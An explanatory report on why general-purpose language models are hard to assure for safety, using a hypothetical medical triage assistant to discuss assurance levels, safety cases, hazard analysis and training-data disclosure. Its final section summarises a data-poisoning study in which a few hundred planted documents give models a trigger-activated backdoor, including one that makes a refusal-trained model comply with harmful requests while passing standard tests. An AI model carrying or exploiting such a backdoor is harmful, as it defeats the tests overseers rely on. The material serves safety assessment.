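# Why general-purpose language models are hard to assure, and what external evidence can establish

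## What assurance requires, and the two kinds of evidence

Safety assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that a system's harmful failures will stay within a stated bound. This is separate from trying to make the system safe. An assurer, who may be a safety engineer, an independent assessor or a regulator, has to make or judge the claim that a braking system, for example, is safe enough for a given use. Aviation, rail and nuclear power have practised assurance for decades, with methods that depend heavily on knowing how a system works inside.

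General-purpose language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar products, are poorly suited to these methods. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then find out what it can do. No one yet understands a finished model well enough to predict how it will respond to everything people type into it. Organisations in health care, law and software use these models anyway, so an assurer depends largely on evidence from outside the model: tests, automatic checks on its outputs, human review and records of use. How much this evidence can establish depends on what the assurer has to show.

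### A justified bound on failures

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely. "Rarely" must be given as a number, such as once in a million demands, where a demand is one occasion when someone calls on the system to do its job. In the standard vocabulary they use, a failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that its makers specified or that people implicitly expect. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a design mistake or a broken component. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm in a particular use.

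A developer can improve a system without assuring it. Suppose retraining halves a model's rate of dangerous answers. If the old rate was unknown, so is the new one, and it may still be a hundred times too high. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome recent work on AI reliability but say it "does not amount to assurance", which needs a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. The bound applies to frequency because engineers generally treat risk as severity multiplied by frequency, so for a harm of fixed severity, limiting how often it happens limits the risk.

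The required bound varies enormously. Civil aviation is near the strict end, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected in the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. For a modern type, that is between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the bound is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby call this level of assurance "strong" (10⁻⁹). They use "modest" for about one failure in a million (10⁻⁶) and "weak" for about one in a thousand (10⁻³). They also suggest an "exceptional" level of 10⁻¹² for systems that might pose a risk to humanity's existence.

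These labels are rough. Bloomfield and Rushby call the allocations speculative, and the unit varies by system between hours, miles and demands. Still, each step is a factor of a thousand. An AI model that gets 99.9% of its test questions right has an excellent benchmark score, but that score would support only weak assurance even if it held up in real use.

Arithmetic also can't determine which level a system needs. It may not be enough for a self-driving car to cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenth as many deaths would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought 320 caused by driverless cars would still be a disaster. If he is right, people will hold a machine to a much stricter standard than the person it replaces, and there is no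 obvious reason why medical advice should be an exception.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. What the model has learned in training is spread across the weights, with no separate list of facts or rules that an inspector could read.

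The network takes in a piece of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In symbols, if θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ for the text so far, it computes

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ).

Ordinary software then samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Because sampling normally involves chance, the same question can get different answers. An operator can reduce the chance involved by always taking the most probable token, but the answer may still change when a user rewords the question or mentions something irrelevant.

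The weights get their values in two stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network does badly. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations between nurses and patients. They may also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards answers that people have rated highly. Nobody decides at either stage what the model should do in each case and programs it accordingly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover the resulting capabilities after training,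 whereas a conventional engineer would have defined them beforehand.

A business steers the finished model with a prompt, which is text that goes into the network before the user's words. The prompt gives instructions, such as what tone to use, which subjects to avoid and when to ask a further question. It doesn't change the weights. The business will usually add other parts too, such as a chat window, a filter that blocks certain outputs or a link to a database. Engineers call the network alone the model and the whole assembly the system. Often the business doesn't have the weights and uses the model through an application programming interface (API), sending text to another company's computers and getting text back.

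### A triage assistant

Suppose a health service puts a triage assistant on its website. Patients describe their symptoms, and the assistant asks questions, then recommends emergency care, seeing a doctor that day, a routine appointment, or self-care at home. The company that makes the assistant has bought access to a general-purpose language model through an API and written a long prompt for it.

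The most serious hazard is that someone having a heart attack describes it as indigestion and the assistant recommends an antacid. Too many false alarms would also crowd the emergency department, and the model may make things up. Bloomfield and Rushby mention Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text software, which can add phrases that nobody spoke. In medical record-keeping, this can put the wrong drugs on a patient's list. They point out that choosing a specific use also removes some hazards. A system for medical advice doesn't need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and its builders can prevent it from doing so.

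The assurer of the triage assistant will have to support many claims, but one will do to begin with:

*Among consultations in which the patient needs emergency care, the assistant recommends something less urgent in no more than one in 10,000.*

The figure is only an illustration. It falls between weak and modest on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale. If 20,000 people who needed emergency care used the assistant in a year, the figure would allow two missed emergencies on average. Engineers alone should not decide whether that is tolerable.

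The opening words of the claim matter as much as the number. Suppose one consultation in 50 is an emergency, and someone restates the bound as one missed emergency in 10,000 consultations of every kind. Those 10,000 consultations would include about 200 emergencies, so an assistant that missed one in every 200 emergencies would pass.

### How engineers assure conventional software

An assurer sets out the support for such a claim in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from its safety standard, defines this as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice became formal in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Many safety cases consist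 of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, like the one about missed emergencies. Evidence is a test result, measurement or other fact that people can check. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. If the triage company offers a thousand simulated consultations as evidence, the argument has to explain why simulated patients are enough like real ones.

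For conventional software most of the support comes from the way engineers develop it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out the process in eight steps, with an aircraft's autopilot as their example:

1. Engineers describe the environment: the aeroplane, the weather, the sensors and how often they break, the pilots.
2. They write the system requirements, which cover what the system must bring about in that environment and leave open how. Holding the aircraft's altitude within a certain range is a requirement.
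3. They analyse hazards, looking for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system's behaviour and set acceptable failure rates.
5. They validate those requirements by checking that, between them, they remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own (a fire-suppression system may fail, for example), so the work goes round again until it settles.
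6. They write a specification of how the system is to work.
7. They implement it, and verify that the specification and the implementation satisfy the safety requirements.
8. They put together the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three checks. Engineers have to show that the specification captures the requirements (intent), that the implementation matches the specification (correctness), and that anything in the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect (innocuity). In their example of innocuity, a program needs a few trigonometric functions but includes a whole mathematical library, so somebody has to show that the rest of the library is harmless. In a triage assistant built on a general-purpose model, almost everything is surplus to the requirements, since the same weights that answer questions about chest pain can also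 produce sonnets, tax advice and computer code.

All this labour is necessary because testing alone would take far too long to establish a bound like one in a billion. Engineers instead examine the design and the code, and become confident that they contain few faults or none. From this they infer that failures will be rare, and a feasible amount of testing then adds to their confidence. Feakins and colleagues likewise argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test aircraft stay in the air.

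The record in aviation is good evidence that the method works, and also shows where it is weakest. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the techniques are mostly code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and testing. They trace the software-related accidents to earlier steps, above all to requirements that did not deal with every hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the possibility of a false reading from a single sensor. So a good deal could still go wrong even if engineers understood the code completely.

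With machine learning that understanding is missing, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult. General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult, because the developer does not know which environment the model will end up in, so that work falls to whoever builds the application. In the triage example, the company that makes the assistant can study its patients and list the hazards, but it cannot see inside the model. The company that trained the model has the weights and the training records but knows nothing about these patients, and even its own engineers cannot explain in any detail how the weights produce an answer. Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at York, writes in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that nobody understands generative AI as fully as people understood earlier computer systems. He argues that where the risks are high, its users need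 to build a wider system around it that compensates for its potential to go wrong.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic evidence

*AI Guardrails: Concepts, Models and Methods*, a white paper by McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli announced in the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), provides two terms for this shift, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Intrinsic properties and risk controls belong to the model itself, and extrinsic ones lie outside it. Risk controls on a language model are commonly called guardrails, and are most often filters on its inputs or outputs.

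This report also applies the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to evidence, which goes slightly beyond the white paper. Intrinsic evidence comes from the model's weights, its internal computation, and the data and process that produced it. Extrinsic evidence comes from the model's observable behavior and the controls around it. In the autopilot's safety case, a review of the source code is intrinsic evidence and a flight test is extrinsic.

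The extension is useful because a control and the evidence that it works can be of different kinds. Suppose the triage company pays for fine-tuning so that the model stops recommending doses of prescription drugs. That control is intrinsic because it changes the weights. But the company cannot tell from the new weights whether the change worked. It has to ask the model several thousand questions about doses and count how often it still recommends a dose, and that count is extrinsic evidence.

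Some evidence, such as a chain of thought, could be either intrinsic or extrinsic. A chain of thought is a passage of intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. Suppose the triage assistant writes a passage that mentions the patient's age, considers a heart attack and dismisses it. If the passage faithfully reflects the computation that led to the answer, it is valuable intrinsic evidence. But the model generated the passage token by token, by the same sampling as the answer, so a reviewer who reads it may not be seeing how the model reached its answer. A cautious reviewer would count a chain of thought as extrinsic until someone has shown that it tracks what happens inside the model.

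Engineers disagree about how much credit an assurer may give to the model itself, but few assurers of a bought-in model have much intrinsic evidence. The triage company might get a summary of the training data from its supplier, and perhaps a report of the supplier's own tests, which is second-hand extrinsic evidence, but it will not normally get the weights. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can update a model without notice, so the company cannot freeze the configuration it assured. After an update, the results from the thousands of questions about doses are evidence about a model that patients no longer use.

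## Open-ended tasks leave no fixed requirements to verify

Even if the supplier in the triage example promised never to change its model and handed over the weights and training records, the triage company would still need requirements to check the model against. The people who train a general-purpose model don't write requirements about when to recommend emergency care. Engineers do know how to write requirements for narrower machine-learning models.

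### Assuring a pedestrian detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's six-stage method for building a safety case for one learned component of a larger system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars that runs in a simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, the car brakes if a neural network classifies the object in a camera image as a pedestrian.

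The first stage, scoping, begins with the whole vehicle. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network has classified as a person. Either could kill someone. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do very little about a car that suddenly stops by itself. The engineers covered both hazards with one safety requirement, that the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then worked out which part of this requirement the neural network has to satisfy.

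In the second stage they turn that part into measurable quantities. "Identify pedestrians" is too vague for a network that draws rectangles on images, so Hawkins and colleagues give a more precise example, in which no rectangle may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that would contain the whole person. For SMIRK, the network had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and locate each person to within 50 centimetres. A 7% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because the camera supplies ten images a second. Another requirement was that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the network should miss a pedestrian no more than once.

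The remaining stages follow from these requirements. In the third, engineers specify and collect the data, for instance by requiring images taken from the height of the car's own camera. In the fourth, they train the model, test it and choose between versions, which may mean accepting more false detections in return for fewer missed pedestrians. In the fifth, they verify the model on images its developers have never seen, because the developers could otherwise tune the model to them. In the last, they install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions behind the earlier work. If they assumed daylight, for example, the car can measure the light and return control to the driver at dusk.

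Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operating domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work, as small as they could. The car drives on a single-lane country road between green fields, at no more than 70 km/h, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves at a constant speed. The safety case still needed 34 pieces of documentation and evidence, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should put SMIRK in a real vehicle. They took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, although they checked in simulation that it suited their system. A precise requirement can be somewhat arbitrary, but an engineer can still check whether the network meets it.

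### Trying the first stage on a general-purpose model

To begin the first stage, an engineer needs the safety requirements of the wider system, descriptions of that system and its environment, and an account of what the learned component does within the system. Each of these is hard to write for a language model before someone has chosen a use for it.

A general-purpose language model continues a piece of text, which could mean translating a contract, advising a patient or writing a eulogy. A mistake in each task would harm different people in different ways, so the model has no single function from which to derive safety requirements. Its environment includes everything that anyone might type, so engineers cannot list every condition and check that the tests include it, as they can with the light conditions in test images of a country road.

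It is also unclear what would count as a correct answer. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the risks of these models to their degrees of freedom in output, the number of values that can vary independently in the response to a given input. A classifier has a small, fixed number. A program that summarises an article by copying out its main sentences has more, depending on the article's length, and one that writes a summary in its own words has far more. In the paper's example, a rewritten summary of a text about two contestants adds that one of them had a strong chance of winning "as expected", although the source did not say that anyone expected it. Software can check copied sentences against the original, but a person has to read the rewritten summary and decide whether "as expected" matters.

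Patro and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the possible responses as usually uncountably infinite, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers. There are still far too many for an assurer to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers that are 100 tokens long. A great many of them would be acceptable replies to a worried patient, and nobody can write down a rule that separates these from the rest.

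Hawkins and colleagues describe part of this difficulty as a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a learned component and the explicit requirements that engineers use to build and check it. The gap widens as people hand over more of their perception and judgement. They add that developers often let the training data stand in for requirements, which is convenient but becomes a problem when someone has to show that the system will control a rare event such as an accident. For a language model, the closest substitute for requirements is training data drawn from a large part of the web, which includes a lot of bad medical advice.

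AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, so none of this is a defect in it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) reserve AMLAS for models with a specific purpose and give general-purpose models a separate safety argument about dangerous capabilities and the guardrails that control them.

### How hazard analysis works

AMLAS also depends on hazard analysis, which engineers start before the first stage and return to when they find new ways for the model to fail. One common technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A group of people who know the system take each of its functions in turn and use a list of guidewords to imagine how it might depart from what they intended. They then ask what could cause each departure and whether it could hurt anyone. McDermid and colleagues give four guidewords from the version that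 chemical engineers apply to flows through pipes. A group might use them on the braking system and the triage assistant like this:

| Guideword | Braking system | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | The assistant never mentions emergency care to someone having a heart attack |
| Commission | The car brakes for a traffic cone | The assistant sends someone with a cold to the emergency department |
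| Too much | The car brakes at full force when gentle braking would do | The assistant asks 20 questions before telling a patient to call an ambulance |
| Other than | The detector puts the pedestrian in the wrong place | The assistant gives a child's parent advice meant for adults |

Other techniques connect these departures to particular parts. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from a hazard and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from the ways a part can fail and work forward to the consequences.

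The guidewords are useful because the group applying them knows what the system is for. Suppose someone asks a general-purpose model how much paracetamol is dangerous. Leaving out the figure is an omission if the person asking is a parent deciding where to keep the medicine, but giving it is a commission if the person is suicidal. The words on the screen may be identical in both cases, so the group has no intended behaviour to compare the answer with until it knows who is asking and why. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of deviation works, "up to a point", for conventional systems because their scope is so tight, and say that applying it to general-purpose AI would need more conceptual and experimental work.

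Some hazards also arise without any malfunction. Car engineers have a separate standard for these, called safety of the intended function, which covers cases such as a car whose sensors were never good enough for fog. This kind of hazard is common with general-purpose models. For example, a model can cause harm by correctly following a user's request for clear bomb-making instructions.

### Upstream and downstream safety

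Developers of the largest models have responded by assessing the model itself, which McDermid and colleagues call upstream safety. At the time they wrote, Google DeepMind's framework had thresholds for dangerous capabilities in autonomy, biological weapons, cyber-attacks and machine-learning research, and OpenAI's had a similar list. Downstream safety is the older practice of assessing a system where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home might need a limit on its grip because it touches frail people. If the same robot worked in a factory, the most important control might be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

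Experience in the car industry suggests that it may be hard to do an upstream assessment once and have every downstream assurer rely on it. The industry's standard ISO 26262 includes a similar idea, the "safety element out of context", which is a part that engineers analyse without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, and they give the example of a flat electric motor on which one of them advised. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. A motor that suddenly speeds up could drag the car to one side in one layout and push it straight ahead in another. Analysing the motor out of context is therefore more work than analysing it in a finished car, even though the motor looks simpler than the car, because engineers have to work through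 every layout instead of one.

A motor supplier could state which layouts it has assumed and leave customers to check that theirs is among them, because there are only a few ways to attach a motor to a car. A language-model supplier that tried this would have to either omit most of its customers' uses or describe those uses so broadly that customers would learn little from the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a general-purpose tool will face more demands in total than any one application built on it, so it should perhaps meet a higher standard of assurance, although it is harder to assure.

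Upstream work can still help the downstream assurer. McDermid and colleagues suggest that researchers could use it to identify general classes of deviation, though they call this proposal speculative. Analysts who know a particular use would still have to interpret each class for that use. One such class is distributional shift, where the conditions a model is used in differ from those in its training data. For a self-driving car, an analyst might ask whether French and German road signs differ in ways that affect how far away the car can recognise them. For the triage assistant, an analyst might ask whether older patients describe chest pain in words that were rare in the training text.

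### Success on one task says little about the next

An upstream assessment would be much more useful if a model that did well on hard tasks could be relied on for easier ones. Employers and licensing bodies routinely make this inference about people. Someone who can pass a medical exam can almost certainly count the tablets in a packet. Human abilities go together in familiar ways, so passing an exam is evidence of many abilities it does not test.

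Language models break this pattern often enough that people speak of their "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between what they can and cannot do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an especially wide gap. It tested six leading models and three people on 85 problems across 17 visual tasks, such as counting the separate regions in a picture or the loops in a tangle. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 problems, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on tests of reasoning and programming, solved 3.5%.

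With only five problems per task, a single score of zero means little, since a model that normally succeeded 40% of the time would have about an 8% chance of failing all five. The overall gap is far too large to be luck. However, it concerns images, and the triage assistant reads text. Newer models may also do much better, because particular weaknesses can disappear within months. A bigger concern for assurers is that strong results in reasoning and programming did so little to predict the failures. The models' successes also overlapped only weakly, so one model's results were a poor guide to another's.

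*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on some of the small, tedious jobs that behavioural economists pay volunteers to do. The models averaged 100% on adding numbers and 94.1% on decoding letters with a key, but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, even though economists had traditionally regarded addition as more mentally demanding. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy fell as tasks became more tedious. It also introduces puzzles that small changes of wording make much easier. The triage company could do the same with a difficult case that the assistant gets right, adding a sentence that makes the emergency obvious and checking that the assistant still recommends emergency care.

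*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) points out that a correct output on one occasion does not ensure a correct one on the next, even on the same task, and that benchmarks often include many related questions without reporting how consistently a model answers any one of them. After the triage assistant correctly answers a question about a heart attack, an assurer therefore can't assume that it will do so again, let alone that it will recognise a stroke.

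### What restriction to one use recovers

Nobody has to assure a general-purpose model for everything. The triage company uses it for one job and can write requirements for that job. This argument is largely right, and it is the best one for assessing these models in a particular application.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers can foresee the hazards of an AI system with a specific function, and they suggest starting by imagining a careless or malicious person in the system's place. Twitter users took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post racist messages, and Bloomfield and Rushby say Microsoft should have anticipated this. The triage company could ask what goes wrong when a tired nurse answers the telephone, or when a patient exaggerates to get an earlier appointment. Engineers can also use human performance to make a first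 estimate of a tolerable failure rate.

The company can define an operating domain too, such as adults in Britain who are describing their own symptoms in English. It can still set some pass criteria, because the assistant has to end with one of four recommendations. Hawkins and colleagues discuss an eye-disease model that sorts patients in almost the same way, as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. Its assessors could count each type of mistake separately and compare the model with specialists. The model classified urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one specialist did so 20 times on the same cases. The triage company could produce a similar table if clinicians agreed on the right recommendation for each test case.

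But the eye-disease model receives scans and can return only a category, whereas the triage assistant receives whatever the patient types, which may be about a child, a dog or a tax return even if the operating domain excludes them. SMIRK has a component that rejects images unlike those in its training data. A similar check would do little for the triage company, even if it had the supplier's training data, because that data includes so much text that almost any message resembles something in it. The company would need a separate way to recognise messages outside its own operating domain, and somebody would have to assure that as well.

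The assistant also explains its recommendations, and it might choose the right one but explain it so reassuringly that the patient stays at home. The company could prevent this by letting the model select one of four fixed messages and showing the patient nothing else. Patro and colleagues reject rigid limits like this because these suppress the abilities that make general-purpose models valuable. In triage that loss may be acceptable, although the patient could no longer ask what the recommendation means. The model could also still choose the wrong message.

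Instructions and extra training restrict a model less than they appear to. Abilities that the application doesn't need remain in the weights, and a prompt only makes them less likely to appear. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose can accidentally weaken its existing protections. They are more hopeful about giving the model a document and asking it to work only from that, since this leaves less room for invented material. The triage company could supply the health service's guidelines, but the model might still misread them, and if software searches a library for the relevant page, it may find the wrong one.

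### Developers' own specifications

Developers have partly filled the gap by publishing descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, as McDermid and colleagues described it in early 2025, contains broad objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its model Claude. The version that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss consists of a few dozen instructions for choosing between possible answers, such as preferring the one that makes the "fewest assumptions about the user" that the conversation does not support. During training, a second AI system judges answers against these principles, and its judgements help adjust the model.

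These documents describe some intended behaviour that an analyst can compare with what the model does. If the specification tells the model to protect privacy, revealing one patient's details to another is plainly a deviation. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the constitution as a generic contract between the model and its users. They concede that this kind of training seems rather effective, but they also compare it to a fox guarding the henhouse. For assurance, they would want a separate, assured guard to enforce the contract, because training does not guarantee that the model will keep to it.

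Anyone building such a guard must first decide what counts as a breach. An engineer can measure whether a rectangle is more than 10% too large, but two sensible people may disagree about which of two answers is less harmful. The constitution's instructions are also comparative, so they don't define how much harm would make an answer fail, and the least harmful of several answers may still be dangerous. Principles can also conflict. An assistant that avoids unsupported assumptions may keep asking a patient about his chest pain when it should be telling him to call an ambulance. Because developers write these documents for every use at once, they cannot base them on the hazards of any particular use.

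The triage company can write a stricter requirement for itself. For example, it might require the assistant to recommend emergency care, before asking anything else, whenever an adult reports chest pain that has lasted more than 15 minutes. A clinician could check most transcripts against that rule in seconds. But if a patient writes that he has felt "a bit tight since lunch", the clinician has to decide whether the rule applies.

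## What training data can and cannot show

When engineers can't write a rule for every case, they can still examine the examples a model learned from. For a narrow model, this adds a good deal to the safety case. A hospital buying software that reads X-rays can ask which machines took the training images, who labelled them and how many of the patients were women. The triage company would like to ask its supplier similar questions, but it will get few answers, and recent experiments suggest that even complete answers would leave much of the model's behaviour uncertain.

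### Data requirements for a narrow model

In the third stage of AMLAS, engineers set requirements for the data before they collect it. Hawkins and colleagues ask for data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, judged against the conditions in which the model will operate.

Training data is relevant if it matches the conditions in which the model will be used. For a model that reads X-rays in UK hospitals, the images should represent the machines in use there, because other machines process images differently and leave different traces in them. Data is complete if it covers the ways in which the conditions vary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a classifier for 43 types of road sign that must handle seven kinds of weather, seven times of day and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A program can list the combinations with no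 images, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Few projects will fill every gap, but the engineers know where the gaps are and have to explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

The accuracy of training data depends largely on its labels, the answers that people attach to the examples as correct. In a study of retinal scans that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists adjudicated each label instead of settling it by majority vote. Balance concerns the proportions of different kinds of examples in the data. DeepMind reported impressive results for a model that detects acute kidney failure, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male, so the results were a poor guide to how it would perform for women.

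Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. Good data makes it possible to train a model that meets them, but engineers then have to test whether the model does.

### Trillions of tokens and no stated domain

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pre-training corpus of about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A person reading 400 tokens a minute without stopping would need about 170,000 years to finish it. Software can count, sort and search the text, so size alone might be manageable. The harder problem is that the four requirements only have meaning relative to a domain, and the people who assembled the corpus did not have one in mind.

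It is hard to say, for example, which documents are relevant to a triage assistant. An American web page that tells readers to dial 911 is wrong for British patients, but it may help the model learn what a stroke looks like. A novel in which a character clutches his chest may help the model understand a patient who writes vividly. Engineers training a pedestrian detector would throw out an aerial photograph, but a language model gets much of its ability from text unrelated to its eventual use.

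Assessing completeness requires a list of the ways inputs vary. Suppose the triage company describes its patients along ten dimensions, such as age, main symptom and fluency in English, with eight levels each. That makes about a billion combinations, and patients also differ in ways not on the list. A program could search the corpus for examples of each combination, but recognising them in ordinary prose would itself require a language model.

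Accuracy doesn't have its usual meaning in pre-training, because nobody labels the examples. The correct answer at each point is whatever token comes next in the document. If someone wrote on a forum that chest pain is never serious in people under 40, training rewards the model for predicting that sentence, and the data is an accurate record of what the person wrote. Developers can try to remove unreliable pages, but they have to decide what counts as unreliable for every subject at once.

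Whether training data is balanced also depends on the model's use. The road-sign engineers can count the images of each sign, but there is no right ratio of medical textbooks to film reviews until someone has chosen a use. Even then, the right proportions may differ from those in real life. If one consultation in 50 is an emergency, a model might need far more than one emergency in every 50 examples to learn to recognise them.

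The triage company can still apply all four requirements to its own data. If it fine-tunes the model on 5,000 past consultations, clinicians can check the recommendations and count how many patients were over 70. But those consultations are a tiny fraction of what the model has learned from.

### What suppliers disclose

The company will know much less about the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the questions were newer and stricter, with only nine unchanged. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. On the twelve questions about how companies acquired their data, the average score was 31%. On the five about the data itself (its size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and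 whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it), the average was 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero.

| Company | Acquiring the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

Companies have reasons not to disclose their training data. Several are defending copyright lawsuits, and a good recipe for training data is worth money. But Wan and colleagues point out that these pressures don't explain why IBM answered every question while others answered none. Meta and Alibaba scored poorly on data even though they published their models' weights. The triage company could favour a supplier that discloses more, although it might have to accept a less capable model. The index also gives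 points for disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for describing a corpus that is unsuitable for medical advice.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers must identify large public datasets, describe what their crawlers collected and when, and explain how they dealt with copyright and illegal content. They must also list the internet domains from which they scraped the most material, usually the top 10% by size. If they trained on text from other AI models, they must name those models or, if the models are not on the market, describe them.

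The form leaves out most of what an assurer would want to know. Developers report the amount of text, images and other material only by choosing among three very broad ranges, and they don't have to report the mix of sources. They can describe private datasets in general terms unless the use of those datasets is already public knowledge. They don't have to identify individual documents. The triage company might learn that a large medical forum was in the corpus, but not how many of its posts were included or whether anyone had removed the dangerous ones.

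The European Commission designed this form mainly to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection, rather than to assure safety, and it also sought to protect trade secrets. The Commission suggests that businesses building on a model could use the summary to assess how diverse the data is. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

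Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The rules had applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement was not due to start until August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

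### A few hundred documents among millions

Even if a supplier went much further than the law requires and opened its entire corpus to an auditor, the auditor might still miss the documents that matter. One reason is poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change what the model does. The attacker may want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

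Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models normally get more data, so the largest ones trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

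The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and the rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

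Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model with eight billion weights to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without the poisoned examples. An assurer relying on those tests would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning.

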